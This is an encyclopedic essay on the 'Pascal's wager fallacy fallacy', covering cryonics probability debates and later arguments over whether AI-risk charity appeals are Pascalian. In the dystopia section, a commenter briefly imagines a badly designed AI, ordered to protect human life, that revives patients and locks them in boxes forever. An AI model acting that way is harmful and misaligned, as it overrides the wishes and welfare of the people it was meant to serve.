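# The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy: when large stakes are not tiny probabilities

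## Pascal's wager and the argument of the 2009 post

The Pascal's wager fallacy fallacy is the mistake of concluding that a proposal rests on a tiny probability just because its payoff is large. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, coined the name in a March 2009 blog post of the same title (Yudkowsky, 2009). His main example was cryonics, the practice of preserving people at very low temperature after legal death in the hope of reviving them later. The name repeats "fallacy" because most philosophers think something is wrong with Pascal's wager, and Yudkowsky complained that people who accuse others of repeating it often make a mistake of their own.

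### Expected value, the wager and the mugging

Decision theorists compare uncertain options by their expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager*, a game costs $1 to play and pays $3 if a fair coin lands heads. The player ends up either $2 ahead or $1 behind, so the expected value is (2 × ½) + (−1 × ½), or 50 cents, and playing is better than not playing. Because value is multiplied by probability, a large enough prize can make up for a small chance of winning it.

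Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century French mathematician, applied this reasoning to an infinite reward in the unfinished notes now known as the *Pensées*. God either exists or does not, and a person either wagers for God, by living in a way that fosters belief, or wagers against. Wagering for a God who exists brings infinite happiness, and every other outcome has some finite value. If p is the probability that God exists, and f₁, f₂ and f₃ are the finite values, then wagering for God has the expected value ∞ × p + f₁ × (1 − p), which is infinite as long as p is above zero. Wagering against has the expected value f₂ × p + f₃ × (1 − p), which is finite. So a rational person wagers for God, however small that probability is.

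Pascal's calculation includes only one God. The many-gods objection adds others, some of whom might punish the worship Pascal recommends, so the promised rewards no longer all favour it. Diderot remarked in 1746 that an imam could reason the same way. J. L. Mackie added Anabaptists, Mormons and the worshippers of Kali and Odin as candidates, and James Cargile showed that candidates are easy to invent by imagining, for every real number x, a god who likes contemplating x above all else.

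The problem can arise without an infinite payoff. In *Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky, 2007), a stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers from outside our world to kill a number of people too large for anyone to write out. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later turned the problem into a dialogue with easier numbers, *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009). In the dialogue, Pascal puts the probability that the mugger will keep a magical promise at one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger then offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days in return for a wallet worth one happy day. The expected gain is nearly 100 days, so Pascal hands over the wallet. Below, "Pascalian" describes an argument that works only by multiplying a minute probability by an enormous payoff.

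### A lunch and a debate

Yudkowsky was discussing second-order logic over lunch when the conversation turned to why anyone would want a reasoning agent to think about finite numbers with no upper limit. He argued that although the known laws of physics do not let any agent experience an infinite amount of time, our physics may be mistaken. If a person or the human species could have an infinite future, then one mistake that leaves them with a merely very large future outweighs all their finite mistakes combined. His companion asked, "Isn't that a form of Pascal's Wager?" Yudkowsky wrote that he heard this question all the time in discussions of cryonics. One person says that cryonics, if it works, could add at least a thousand years of life, and the other replies that this is Pascal's Wager.

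Cryonics was topical that month because two economists at George Mason University, Robin Hanson and Tyler Cowen, had just argued about it in public. Hanson, who wrote the blog Overcoming Bias, recommended it. His friend Cowen did not, and had given his reasons the previous December in Marginal Revolution's *The best sentence I read yesterday* (2008). Cowen wrote that attention is scarce, and that people with the luxury of thinking big thoughts should direct them at helping others. Pursuing cryonics therefore means giving up whatever else one would have done with the intellectual energy. He added that the universe may be infinite, in which case his copies and near-copies already have a kind of collective immortality. He also asked how likely revival into torture would have to be for permanent death to be the better option.

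Hanson's reply to Cowen in this earlier exchange was *Tyler on Cryonics*, on Overcoming Bias. Cowen linked to a response from Hanson in his own post, which puts the reply around December 2008, about three months before the debate. Hanson asked readers to imagine Cowen fleeing for his life to a distant country, with only a small chance of getting there. He argued that Cowen would surely try, and would not give himself up because other Cowens might exist somewhere in a vast universe. Hanson could respect people who thought cryonics had too little chance of working, but he found most other reactions bizarre.

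The two men then recorded a video dialogue. Cowen's announcement on Marginal Revolution (2009) lists a segment of 12 minutes and 23 seconds on the merits of cryonics, and Econlib (2009), another economics blog, linked to the recording on 15 March. Yudkowsky's post is dated 18 March. He published it on Overcoming Bias instead of the newer site Less Wrong because of the debate.

The written accounts of what Cowen said on camera are second-hand. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post reported that Cowen had explicitly said that decision theory and other standard methods do not apply well to Pascalian cases. In a comment thread on Overcoming Bias, one listener regretted that Cowen had declined to talk through the component probabilities of cryonics, and another mentioned his analogy with belief in angels. A reader at Econlib took Cowen to mean that nobody escapes intuitive bias, so nobody can claim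 that their view is more rational because of the method they used to reach it. That reader found Hanson more convincing and apologised in advance for any misrepresentation. If the report about decision theory is right, Cowen was doubting that the theory applies well to such cases, not inferring that cryonics has a tiny chance of success. None of his written reasons from December rests on a tiny chance either. Yudkowsky could fairly dispute Cowen's earlier decision to count cryonics as a Pascalian case.

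### How the accusation goes wrong

Yudkowsky first argues that the original wager is flawed because of its probabilities, not the size of its reward. He gives two reasons. The Christian God is a very complicated hypothesis, so its probability is exponentially tiny. There are also equally tiny probabilities of opposite payoffs for the same act, since he says the Muslim God will damn people for believing in the Christian one. A commenter objected that Islam counts Christians as people of the Book, who can reach heaven, but the argument would work as well with another god.

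Yet the size of the reward is what sets off the accusation. Someone hears a large number and recognises the shape of a familiar fallacy. He then fills in the rest of the pattern without checking it: the probability must be tiny, and nothing can support the scenario except its payoff. Yudkowsky parodies the reasoning in four lines, which run roughly as follows:

1. Cryonics would pay off hugely if it worked.
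2. So the case for it would hold up even at a tiny probability.
3. So its probability is tiny.
4. So nobody need bother thinking about it.

The mistake is to go from "the argument would hold up even if the probability were tiny" to "the probability is tiny". The first statement describes the argument's margin for error. Suppose a $1 lottery ticket pays $1 million. It is a good buy whether the chance of winning is one in 100,000 or one in three, and the buyer can't infer the odds from the size of the prize. A wide margin is ordinarily a strength. When an engineer says that a bridge could carry ten times its usual traffic, that does not mean the traffic is that heavy.

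The comparison with Pascal was easy to find at the time. In the same month, Fight Aging!'s *A Few Cryonics Posts* summarised a calculation in which Hanson valued a 5 per cent chance of revival. It added that this resembled the structure of Pascal's wager, though someone would no doubt explain why the comparison was inaccurate. Whether or not that estimate is right, 5 per cent is not a tiny probability, and householders insure against fires that are far less likely. People still stretch the comparison in this way. The EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging*, an encyclopedia entry by members of the effective altruism movement, warns that people sometimes apply the term to high stakes whatever the probability.

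The size of a payoff can, however, affect its probability. Bostrom's Pascal gives the mugger one chance in 1,000 of keeping an ordinary promise, but much lower odds when the promised return rises to 2,000 times the contents of the wallet. This is sensible because a larger promise is harder to keep and more attractive to a liar. Some replies to the mugging generalize this into a rule that the chance of anyone having the power to affect 10ⁿ people is roughly 1 in 10ⁿ, as the EA Forum entry explains. Anyone who accepts such a rule may infer a small probability from a vast payoff without committing a fallacy. The rule would barely lower the probability of a thousand extra years for one cryonics patient, but it would greatly lower the probability of an infinite future for the whole species, so Yudkowsky's critic has a stronger case there than the parody allows.

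Yudkowsky also needs to give some reason to think that his own examples are probable enough to take seriously, regardless of their payoffs. For cryonics, he argues that reviving a patient is possible if the brain stores memories in the way neuroscientists now think, no particular catastrophe disrupts the cryonics organisations, and technology keeps advancing towards its physical limits. He calls this the default extrapolation from known neuroscience. He regards bad outcomes, such as waking in a dystopia that does not let people die, as too exotic to offset the good ones. This reasoning supports the idea independently of its payoff, but the post gives no figure for the probability of each condition or of revival overall.

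The grounds for an infinite future are more abstract. In current physics, time goes on forever, but a finite amount of matter can carry out only a finite amount of computation, and the universe is expanding too fast for anyone to gather an infinite amount of matter. The speed of light and the limits on quantum information make immortality harder still. But many simple sets of physical laws would permit computations that never stop. Yudkowsky's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few fixed rules, in which one can build a computer that runs indefinitely. One more discovery on the scale of quantum mechanics or special relativity might therefore show that our physics allows unbounded computation. He argues that laws of this kind make up a large part of the possible physical laws, whereas the Christian God is a single possibility picked out for no good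 reason. This gives some reason not to set the probability at practically zero, but Yudkowsky does not explain how to get from the share of imaginable laws to a probability about the actual ones.

The post has nothing in it about risk from artificial intelligence. Cryonics and the infinite future are its only examples.

### Does the diagnosis fit the wager?

The first flaw Yudkowsky identifies, the tiny probability, is an odd objection to Pascal's own argument. An infinite reward has infinite expected value whether its probability is one in two or one in a trillion. Pascal built the wager so that the size of the probability would not matter. A critic who accepts the infinite reward and the rule of maximising expected value would have to argue that the probability is zero, not just small.

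Many philosophers have therefore looked for the fault elsewhere. Richard Jeffrey and Edward McClennen doubted that infinite value makes sense. Hájek (2003), in *Waging War on Pascal's Wager*, instead granted every premise and argued that the conclusion still does not follow. Suppose someone tosses a coin and wagers for God only if it lands heads. Half of infinity is infinity, so this plan has the same expected value as wagering for God outright. The same is true of wagering only if a die lands six, or only if a meteor tunnels through a mountain. It is also true of having a beer and ignoring the wager, because a person who does that still has some positive chance of ending up a believer. Every act has infinite expected value, so comparing expected values gives no reason to choose one over another. Hájek concludes that either decision theory or the naive use of infinite values within it must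 change.

On this account the problem is the payoff, the one feature that Yudkowsky had said was not at fault. His point still holds when payoffs are finite. A one-in-ten chance of a thousand years of life has an expected value of a hundred years, and a one-in-a-million chance has an expected value of about nine hours, so a critic has to argue about the probability. But in the lunchtime example Yudkowsky said that losing an infinite future outweighs all finite mistakes, which repeats Pascal's multiplication. Any act leaves some chance of an infinite future, so by Hájek's reasoning every act has infinite expected value, including the act that Yudkowsky called the one great mistake. His case that unbounded computation is reasonably likely cannot help, because the expected value is infinite even at a lower probability.

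George Schlesinger proposed a tie-breaker that might rescue the example. He held that, among options with infinite expected value, one should choose the one most likely to yield the prize. Under that rule, probabilities matter again, and it is a mistake to cut oneself off from an infinite future. But the rule helps Pascal just as much, as Schlesinger intended, and Hájek replies that Pascal never stated it. One commenter on the 2009 post similarly suggested that the better reason to ignore Christianity is that thinking about it distracts from more probable routes to enormous payoffs, such as strange physics or the possibility that we live in a simulation. This argument supports choosing among Pascalian bets but gives no reason to refuse them.

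Yudkowsky admits in the notes at the end of his post that finite payoffs are not entirely safe either, and that the wager is a serious problem for anyone who uses a complexity prior. A prior is the probability a person gives a hypothesis before looking at the evidence. A complexity prior sets it by the length of the shortest computer program that would generate the hypothesis, and each extra bit halves the probability. This is a precise version of Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations. But a short program can describe a gigantic number. In the notation Yudkowsky used for the mugging, 3^^3 is 7,625,597,484,987, and 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents with that many threes in it. The mugger's threat involves 3^^^^3 people. Each new arrow takes only a few more bits to describe, so it cuts the probability by a modest factor while increasing the stakes enormously. The first charge against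 the wager was that its probability is exponentially tiny in the complexity of the hypothesis, but such a probability can still be far too large to make the payoff harmless.

The case against the wager then rests mainly on rival gods cancelling each other out. In 2007 Yudkowsky had thought this easy. He wrote that there is an Allah for every Christ, and even a "Professor God" who admits only atheists to heaven, and that since the rewards are all infinite, one can say they cancel out. But infinity minus infinity is undefined, so the expected-value formula gives no answer when the same act carries some chance of infinite reward and some chance of infinite punishment. If the stakes are finite but astronomical, the probabilities have to balance almost perfectly for the gods to cancel, because the stakes multiply any small difference.

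*Where Does Pascal's Wager Fail?*, an earlier post on the same blog, Overcoming Bias, had already given reasons to doubt that the probabilities of the Christian God and an anti-Christian god balance. The anti-Christian god, who punishes exactly those whom the Christian God rewards, seems to take more bits to describe, because the description must contain all of Christianity plus a little extra. Evidence could also upset the balance. Billions of people believe the Christian message, and there is no obvious reason why that should be exactly as likely if the message is a trap as if it is true.

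Commenters in 2009 also debated whether opposite hypotheses cancel. One said that the probabilities almost certainly would not match. Another, Pablo, answered that beliefs can be too vague for either side to count as more probable. The reply was that an ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power would still find some imbalance, which would make further study of the question infinitely valuable. A commenter called Nick insisted that Christianity and its exact opposite must cancel, and was told to think about which minds might evolve and what they might choose to simulate. He conceded that he had been considering only the complexity of the hypotheses and not the behaviour of agents.

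In a comment on the earlier post, another reader had questioned whether any of this explains why people reject Pascal's wager. He wrote that if a completely trustworthy source told him the only possibilities were the Catholic God and no god, the many-gods objection would no longer apply, but he would still think the wager a bad deal. He guessed that this was because an eternity in hell does not sound much worse to a human brain than a hundred years there.

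## Cryonics: was the comparison with Pascal unfair?

Several readers of Yudkowsky's 2009 post, *The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy*, thought he had been too hard on people who bring up Pascal. In the comments, a reader who signed as g imagined the conversation from their side. An advocate of cryonics says the payoff could be a thousand extra years of life, but doesn't say how likely that is, what could go wrong, or how much a thousand years is worth, although the tenth century may well add less than the first. g found the same gaps in Pascal's argument, and thought it reasonable to ask "Isn't that a form of Pascal's wager?" because the question gives the advocate a chance to fill them. g agreed that it would be a poor excuse for ending the conversation. But g saw no grounds for thinking that people who ask it reason as badly as Yudkowsky's parody suggests, and charged him with a "Pascal's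 Wager Fallacy Fallacy Fallacy".

Some advocates did argue in the way g described. Timwi's *Cryonics and Pascal's wager* reports that the case for cryonics at a Less Wrong meet-up in Cambridge, England, in February 2011 amounted to "what have you got to lose?" In 2009 another Less Wrong commenter had gone further, with an argument that is Pascalian by any definition. He reasoned that a dead person cannot enjoy anything, so anyone who can afford cryonics and has no better way to stay alive should buy it "no matter how low the probability of cryonics working". He admitted that this might have him paying for one trillionth of a chance after another until his money ran out.

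Another reader of Yudkowsky's post suggested why people so readily compare cryonics to Pascal's wager. Someone who promises a huge benefit from a costly and implausible act may well be a swindler, a person spreading an infectious idea, or a person who enjoys the delusion of having a great cause. Such people tend to have bad but persuasive arguments, and a listener who analyses them may end up convinced, so it is safer to use any excuse to stop thinking about them. This is decent advice for dealing with salesmen, but it doesn't help anyone estimate whether cryonics works, and a listener who followed it would reject true claims as readily as false ones.

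Anna Salamon, who later co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, saw a danger in excuses of that kind. Many people meet Pascal's wager before they have learned to reason well, dislike its conclusion, and look for any way to reject it. A false excuse about a matter of fact, such as the motion of the moon, would do little damage. But people usually adopt rules of method, such as the rule that expected value does not apply to very large payoffs, and then apply those rules to other decisions, including cryonics. Salamon was not endorsing the wager. Her warning applies to anyone who rejects expected value to escape Pascal's conclusion, but not to g, who was asking for the numbers that an expected-value calculation needs.

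### A future one cannot leave

Yudkowsky had dismissed the risk of waking in a dystopia as too exotic to offset the good outcomes. One commenter replied that a low probability isn't enough to dismiss a risk without also considering how bad the outcome would be. Yvain, the pseudonym of the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, thought the probability wasn't low either. He argued that present-day societies forbid suicide but can do little to enforce the ban, whereas a future society with total surveillance could enforce it. A society that can revive the frozen would also have conquered death, so a patient could not wait to die of old age. Yvain put the chance that he would be unable to die again at about 50 per cent. He could also imagine a dictator with mind control, or a badly designed AI with orders to protect human life, which might revive the patients and lock them in little boxes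 forever. He expected to enjoy a thousand years but not eternity, so the bad outcome seemed to him both more likely and more extreme than the good one.

Yudkowsky replied that he had never claimed the good and bad outcomes were equally intense. If a good revival is a hundred times likelier than an inescapable bad one, cryonics does more harm than good only if the bad one is more than a hundred times as bad as the good one is good, both measured against staying dead. He thought good revivals were much likelier, partly because most AIs that go wrong would take people apart and leave nobody to suffer. He also objected that, by the same logic, a purely self-interested person should not want to go on living now, since someone might be finishing an AI in a basement today. Yvain answered that he had a family, a debt to society and some power to improve the future, though he conceded that he might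 be wrong about growing tired of life.

Timwi raised a similar worry about waking up as a slave. Most people who replied said that a society able to revive the dead would have cheaper labour. One commenter disagreed, citing Hanson's argument that software copies of human minds would multiply until wages fell to subsistence, at which point some copies might sell themselves to survive.

Neither Yvain nor Yudkowsky gave a figure for L/G, so a reader as worried as Yvain could still reasonably refuse cryonics. Yvain disputed the probability and the value of particular outcomes and drew no conclusion from the size of the promised reward, so he was not making the mistake Yudkowsky had complained of.

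### Putting numbers on revival

Salamon's warning unsettled Roko, a contributor to Less Wrong, who wondered whether he had real grounds for preferring cryonics to religion or had picked the conclusion first. In April 2009 he estimated the chance that cryonics would work for a person who died that day, multiplying five probabilities to get 0.228. He said he would give up on cryonics if the chance were below about 1 in 1,000, which he compared to rolling four sixes with four dice. He wrote that no heaven could be good enough to matter to him at longer odds. Another user, g, replied with an estimate that used seven factors and came out much lower.

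| Step | Roko | g |
|---|---|---|
| Civilisation survives | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| The patient gets prompt, competent freezing | 0.8 | 0.25 |
| Enough brain structure survives the process | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| The provider keeps the patient frozen | 0.8 | 0.25 |
| Revival takes place in a decent society | 0.95 | 0.25 |
| Technology makes revival feasible | not listed | 0.5 |
| The new life is good and long enough | not listed | 0.5 |
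| Product | 0.228 | 3/2048, about 0.0015 |

g's figure is about 1 in 680, which clears Roko's cut-off. g still declined to sign up, because the money could do more for g's family in the nearer future. Both estimates treat a horrible revival as no worse than a failed one, so Yvain's objection does not show up in either.

In a 2013 thread, a commenter who had signed up for cryonics gave a shorter list of probabilities: 0.95 that the mind depends only on the physical brain, 0.8 that freezing preserves the information, 0.3 that someone develops affordable technology to recover it, and 0.2 that the provider lasts and someone bothers with the revival. The product is 4.6 per cent, which the commenter rounded to 5 and compared to health risks that people take seriously. Another reader pointed out that the list left out the chance of dying in a way that allows good preservation. A third had checked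 the statistics for his own age group and found that over half of deaths were sudden or destructive, compared with about 15 per cent at ages 45 to 54, so the estimate for a young person should fall by about half.

In a calculation quoted by Fight Aging!, Hanson estimated how much a 5 per cent chance of revival is worth. He assumed an income of $50,000 a year and valued each year of life at twice that, or $100,000. Discounting later years at 2 per cent makes even an endless life worth only $5 million. Hanson halved this, assuming that people only half identify with their revived selves, and took 5 per cent of the remaining $2.5 million. The result is $125,000, about the price of the most expensive cryonics arrangement at the time. Hanson discounted only the years after revival. If he had also discounted an 80-year wait at the same rate, the result would have been about $26,000.

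The blogger Jeff Kaufman had found published estimates of cryonics' chance of success ranging from 1 in 4 to 1 in 435. For *More Cryonics Probability Estimates* (2012), he put 24 questions about possible failures to members of a Less Wrong group on a bus home from New York. Everyone settled on an answer before hearing the others. The six participants, including Kaufman, had the same list and the same explanation of how to use it, but their estimates of success ran from 65 per cent down to Kaufman's 1 in 1,500, almost a thousandfold difference.

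### Does a longer list force a lower answer?

Yudkowsky objected to this whole style of estimate in the 2013 thread, and made a similar complaint that year in an essay about the physicist Enrico Fermi. He said people list the steps that must all go right but forget the different ways each could go right. If one provider fails, another may take over its patients, as had already happened once. If revival is expensive, a rich society may pay for it anyway. Suppose a provider has a 25 per cent chance of lasting, and a failed provider's patients have a 40 per cent chance of rescue. The chance of staying frozen is then 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.4, or 55 per cent, more than double the original 25 per cent.

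Steps can also overlap. *Will Cryonics Work?*, an essay on the website of the cryonics advocate Ralph Merkle, gives the example of requiring civilisation to survive, the cryonics organisation to survive, and somebody to have the money for a revival. An organisation can hardly survive the collapse of civilisation, so multiplying the three as if they were independent counts the same danger more than once. Kaufman had dealt with this in *How Likely Is Cryonics To Work?* (2011) by making each estimate conditional on every earlier step having gone well. *Will Cryonics Work?* gives its own figure of 85 per cent or more, but assumes a good preservation, the expected progress in nanotechnology and no dystopia. Those assumptions rule out most of what worried the other estimators, so the figure is not comparable with theirs.

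g had defended the method in 2009. An estimate ought to fall as one thinks of more things that all have to work, and people who skip this exercise are the ones whose projects run late. Guessing at small pieces is also more reliable than guessing at the whole. Another commenter replied that 3/2048 could be too high by at most 3/2048 but too low by ten times as much, so the average over these possible errors should be higher. g answered with some probability theory: the average of a product of independent quantities equals the product of their averages. If each factor is right on average, so is the total.

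That is correct if the errors are independent. Suppose two factors are each equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9, with an average of 0.5. If they vary independently, their product averages 0.25. If they rise and fall together, it averages (0.01 + 0.81)/2, or 0.41. Someone who is too gloomy about future technology will probably be too gloomy about several steps at once, so g's total may well be somewhat low.

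Still, the length of the list explains little of the disagreement. On the five steps that Roko also considered, g's product is already 39 times smaller than his, and the two extra steps only divide it by a further four. Hanson used ten steps, gave nine of them 80 per cent and one of them 50, and ended up near 7 per cent. One of his readers filled in the same ten steps and reported a chance of about one in a billion. (The reader's numbers actually multiply out to one in seven million.)

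### Evidence about the preserved brain

Members of Kaufman's group disagreed most about whether current methods preserve enough of the brain, even when nothing goes wrong. One person put the chance of failure at zero, while Kaufman put it at 95 per cent. A comment by a specialist in the biochemistry of synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, had persuaded him that cryonics destroys the details on which memory depends. If he had answered 35 per cent, as another member did, his overall odds of cryonics working would have been about 1 in 115.

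In *What are memories made of?* (2025), Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie surveyed 312 neuroscientists about a technique that fixes brain tissue chemically before cooling it. Asked to assume that the procedure had succeeded under ideal conditions, the median respondent saw a 41 per cent chance that the brain would retain enough information for someone, in theory, to decode at least some long-term memories. The median was 40 per cent for the harder task of building a digital copy that behaves like the original. Respondents were divided, with answers clustering around 10 and 75 per cent. Only 12 per cent of the invited memory specialists and 7 per cent of the other neuroscientists responded, and one of the three researchers works for a foundation devoted to this kind of preservation. However, the invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, which should have made it less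 likely to attract enthusiasts for preservation.

Replacing each estimator's figure for preserved structure with 0.41 lowers Roko's total from 23 to 12 per cent, the 2013 commenter's from 4.6 to 2.3 per cent, and g's from 0.15 to 0.12 per cent. Using the pessimistic cluster's figure of 10 per cent instead would still leave Roko's total at 3 per cent. These substitutions are generous because they assume ideal conditions, which real patients rarely get.

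American physicians are more doubtful. The same three researchers put a similar question to 334 of them in October 2025, and *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival* (2026) reports a median estimate of 25.5 per cent. The imagined patient was again preserved as well as possible, within minutes of cardiac arrest and with brain structure intact down to the synapses. Few physicians study how brains store memories, so the neuroscientists' answers deserve more weight on this point.

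Laboratory work has weakened the claim that deep cooling must ruin synapses. German, Akdaş and colleagues (2026), in *Functional recovery of the adult murine hippocampus after cryopreservation by vitrification*, cooled slices of mouse hippocampus, a region essential to memory, into an ice-free glass. After storage for up to a week, the rewarmed synapses could transmit signals again, and repeated stimulation strengthened them, a change that neuroscientists regard as a basis of learning. With whole mouse brains, only about one attempt in three produced usable tissue. The team did not test whether any memory had survived, and a mouse brain, at less than half a gram, is far smaller than a human one. Learned behaviour has survived vitrification in a worm with about 300 neurons, but nobody has independently replicated that result, according to *Extending biostasis to pregnancy*.

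All this makes Kaufman's 95 per cent look too pessimistic for an ideal case, but it doesn't cover delays before freezing or whether providers survive. A commenter in Timwi's thread put the share of firms that last a century at 2 per cent, far below g's 25 per cent and Roko's 80 per cent for provider survival.

### Where "tiny" begins

Commenters immediately objected to Roko's cut-off of 1 in 1,000. The commenter g said that it might explain why Roko was unmoved by Pascal's wager, but not why he should be. Another noted that health and safety decisions often involve one-in-a-million risks. A third pointed out that refusing every bet at odds of 1,000 to 1 implies that no prize is worth more than 1,000 times the stake. That would rule out even a $1 ticket with a 1 in 10,000 chance of winning $1 million.

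At Hanson's valuation of $2.5 million for revival, a $125,000 arrangement needs a 5 per cent chance of success to break even. The 2013 commenter was paying $20 a month for insurance and dues, or $9,600 over 40 years, which needs a chance of about 0.4 per cent. Roko's estimate is well above both thresholds, while g's estimate of 0.15 per cent is below both. A 0.15 per cent chance of revival is worth about $3,700, and a chance of one in seven million is worth 34 cents.

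So on Hanson's figures, the case for cryonics fails long before the probability becomes tiny, and the second line of Yudkowsky's parody, that the argument would hold even at a tiny probability, is not true of Hanson's argument. A sceptic who accepts g's numbers can reject cryonics as a poor purchase without mentioning Pascal. The comparison was unfair to Hanson and the 2013 commenter, who both relied on a chance of around 5 per cent, but fair to the advocate who would have paid however low the odds, because only an unlimited payoff could support his argument.

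## How the argument came to be used about AI risk

Yudkowsky's 2009 post did not mention AI, but AI was his main concern. He had co-founded the organisation later called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which asked donors to help prevent future AI systems from destroying humanity. At stake were the lives of everyone alive and all the generations that might follow. Professional charity evaluators soon asked whether MIRI's appeal to donors was another Pascal's wager.

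### Karnofsky's adjustment

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell in 2007, kept meeting people who thought that charities working against human extinction must be the best ones to support, because saving humanity is so valuable that "any imaginable probability of success" would be enough. He replied in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011) that they were multiplying several rough guesses together and taking the answer at face value. He thought they should combine the estimate with what they already knew about how much good a typical action does, and give the estimate less weight the rougher it was.

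One of his examples is a website that ranks beers. It treats each beer as if it already had ten reviews at the site's average of 3.66 stars out of five. One five-star review raises a beer's score to about 3.8, and a hundred raise it to about 4.9.

Charities have no review counts, so Karnofsky used a statistical model. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, worked out the mathematics. Suppose experience suggests that an action's value is usually near 0, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 1. Someone then estimates that one action is worth X, with an error whose standard deviation is s. If the values and the errors both follow bell curves, the best combined estimate is the average of 0 and X, each weighted by the inverse of its variance (the square of the standard deviation), or X/(s² + 1).

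Karnofsky considered an estimate X so rough that the true value could easily be 0 or 2X. He therefore set s equal to X, and the formula became X/(X² + 1). This reduces a claimed value of 1 to 0.5, 10 to about 0.1, and 100 to about 0.01, so above 1, larger claims have smaller adjusted values. If a donor instead assumes only that the estimate is 99.99 per cent likely to be worthless, the expected value is 0.0001X, which grows without limit as X grows.

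The surprising part of this result depends on assuming that the error grows in step with the claim. If s stayed at 10 while the claim rose from 10 to 100, the adjusted value would rise too, from 0.1 to about 1. Karnofsky's assumption suits a mugger, who can add zeroes at will, but it needs defending when someone has built an estimate from evidence. He marked claims down for being both large and badly supported, not for being large alone, so he was not committing the Pascal's wager fallacy fallacy.

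### How sceptical must the sceptic be?

MIRI paid for a reply, Kaas (2013), *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*. Steven Kaas first restated Karnofsky's point with an invented charity that develops "metawidgets". Its work has a 49.99 per cent chance of being worth nothing, a 50 per cent chance of being worth 1, and a 0.01 per cent chance of being worth 100, so the expected value is 0.51. An analyst then reports that the true value is 100. The analyst is right half the time and otherwise picks one of the three values at random, so a report of 100 is four times as likely if the true value is 100 as if it is not. The expected value rises only to 0.54, because the large payoff was so improbable initially.

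But if the large payoff had started with a probability of 1 per cent, the same report would have brought the expected value to about 4.4. Kaas argued that Karnofsky's conclusion depends on very low starting probabilities. On his bell curve, a value of 10 has about 1/10²² of the probability density of a value of 0, which almost rules it out before anyone looks at the evidence. Kaas quoted the researcher Carl Shulman, who pointed out that vaccination in poor countries appears to save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical spending in rich ones, a gap that would be practically impossible under a bell curve.

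Kaas then estimated how sceptical of AI risk research a donor would have to be to prefer international aid. Anna Salamon had calculated in a talk that the research would save about eight living people per dollar, while good aid saved one for about $1,000, a ratio of roughly 10,000 to one. If the research is worth nothing when Salamon's estimate is wrong, a donor who cares only about people alive today should prefer aid only if they give the estimate less than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right. Counting future generations lowers that threshold much further. To show how low a person's probability could be, Kaas imagined a magic coin that always lands heads if humanity has a vast future that people can save, and is otherwise fair. Someone who would change their mind after 40 heads in a row can't have started with a probability far below one in a trillion.

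The calculation is only as reliable as Salamon's figure, and it leaves out the possibility that the work does harm. Kaas acknowledged that Karnofsky had argued MIRI's approach might itself be dangerous. One reader thought any reasonable person who heard "8 lives saved per dollar" would class it with Pascal's mugging. This is close to the reaction Yudkowsky had complained about in 2009, since nobody can tell from the number of lives per dollar which probabilities went into it.

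Karnofsky replied in the comments that he agreed with Kaas's title. He said his adjustment was meant to defeat appeals from charities that relied on the size of the stakes and had no strong case for their own effectiveness. He also denied that a very low starting probability makes a person closed-minded. If someone picks a random whole number between 1 and 10¹⁰⁰, each number is extremely unlikely, yet most people would believe the announced result at once. In *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), Yudkowsky described a kind of scepticism that evidence can't overcome in this way. Suppose someone holds that a stranger's chance of saving some number of lives is always smaller than one divided by that number. If the number is big enough, that person must keep disbelieving the stranger even after the stranger snaps his fingers and a giant silhouette appears.

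Karnofsky later decided that he had partly misread the people he was arguing with. By 2016 he was running the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation that grew out of GiveWell, and he looked back on the dispute in *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. Most of the MIRI supporters he first met had told him that even an infinitesimal chance of success would make MIRI the best charity. For some time he thought this was the main disagreement, although MIRI itself had always opposed such arguments. After talking more with staff at MIRI and at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, he found that they expected to give positive reasons for fairly high probabilities, sometimes "at least 1%" and sometimes "at least 10%".

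Karnofsky's view of AI risk changed for other reasons. He had assumed that computer scientists ignored MIRI because they knew of strong counterarguments. Then he moved to San Francisco, met people in the field, and found that many had not thought about the question. When Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, he expected AI researchers to ignore it or pan it. Instead it received serious attention, and the criticisms he read did not persuade him. He had changed his estimate of the probability, but he still rejected arguments that relied on an infinitesimal probability.

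### Ten to the fifty-second

People were still using the cruder argument in 2015, when the journalist Dylan Matthews attended an effective altruism conference and complained in Vox that people there defended work on AI risk by citing enormous numbers. They relied on Bostrom's estimate that the future could contain 10⁵² human lives if people settle other solar systems and learn to run human minds on computers. Bostrom had written that even if this estimate has only a 1 per cent chance of being right, cutting the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth far more than a billion lives.

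Matthews objected that nobody knows the probabilities well enough to do this calculation. Giving MIRI $1,000 might lower the chance of catastrophe by 10⁻¹⁷, which would save an expected 10³⁵ lives, or by only 10⁻⁶⁶, which would save practically nobody.

Scott Alexander, who as Yvain had worried about waking from cryonics into a dystopia, replied within days. In *Stop Adding Zeroes* (Alexander 2015), he said that people concerned about AI seldom used the argument and did not depend on it. He also thought Matthews was not justified in using a number like 10⁻⁶⁶. To show how small it is, he described an AI researcher about to switch on a dangerous machine. A tornado sucks the man into the air, a meteorite hits him, and terrorists blow up the building he lands on. That day's newspaper reports an exact tie between Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders, and the dead man has just won the lottery for the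 second week running. Alexander multiplied rough probabilities for all these events and got 10⁻⁶⁵, ten times the probability Matthews gave for a donation doing any good.

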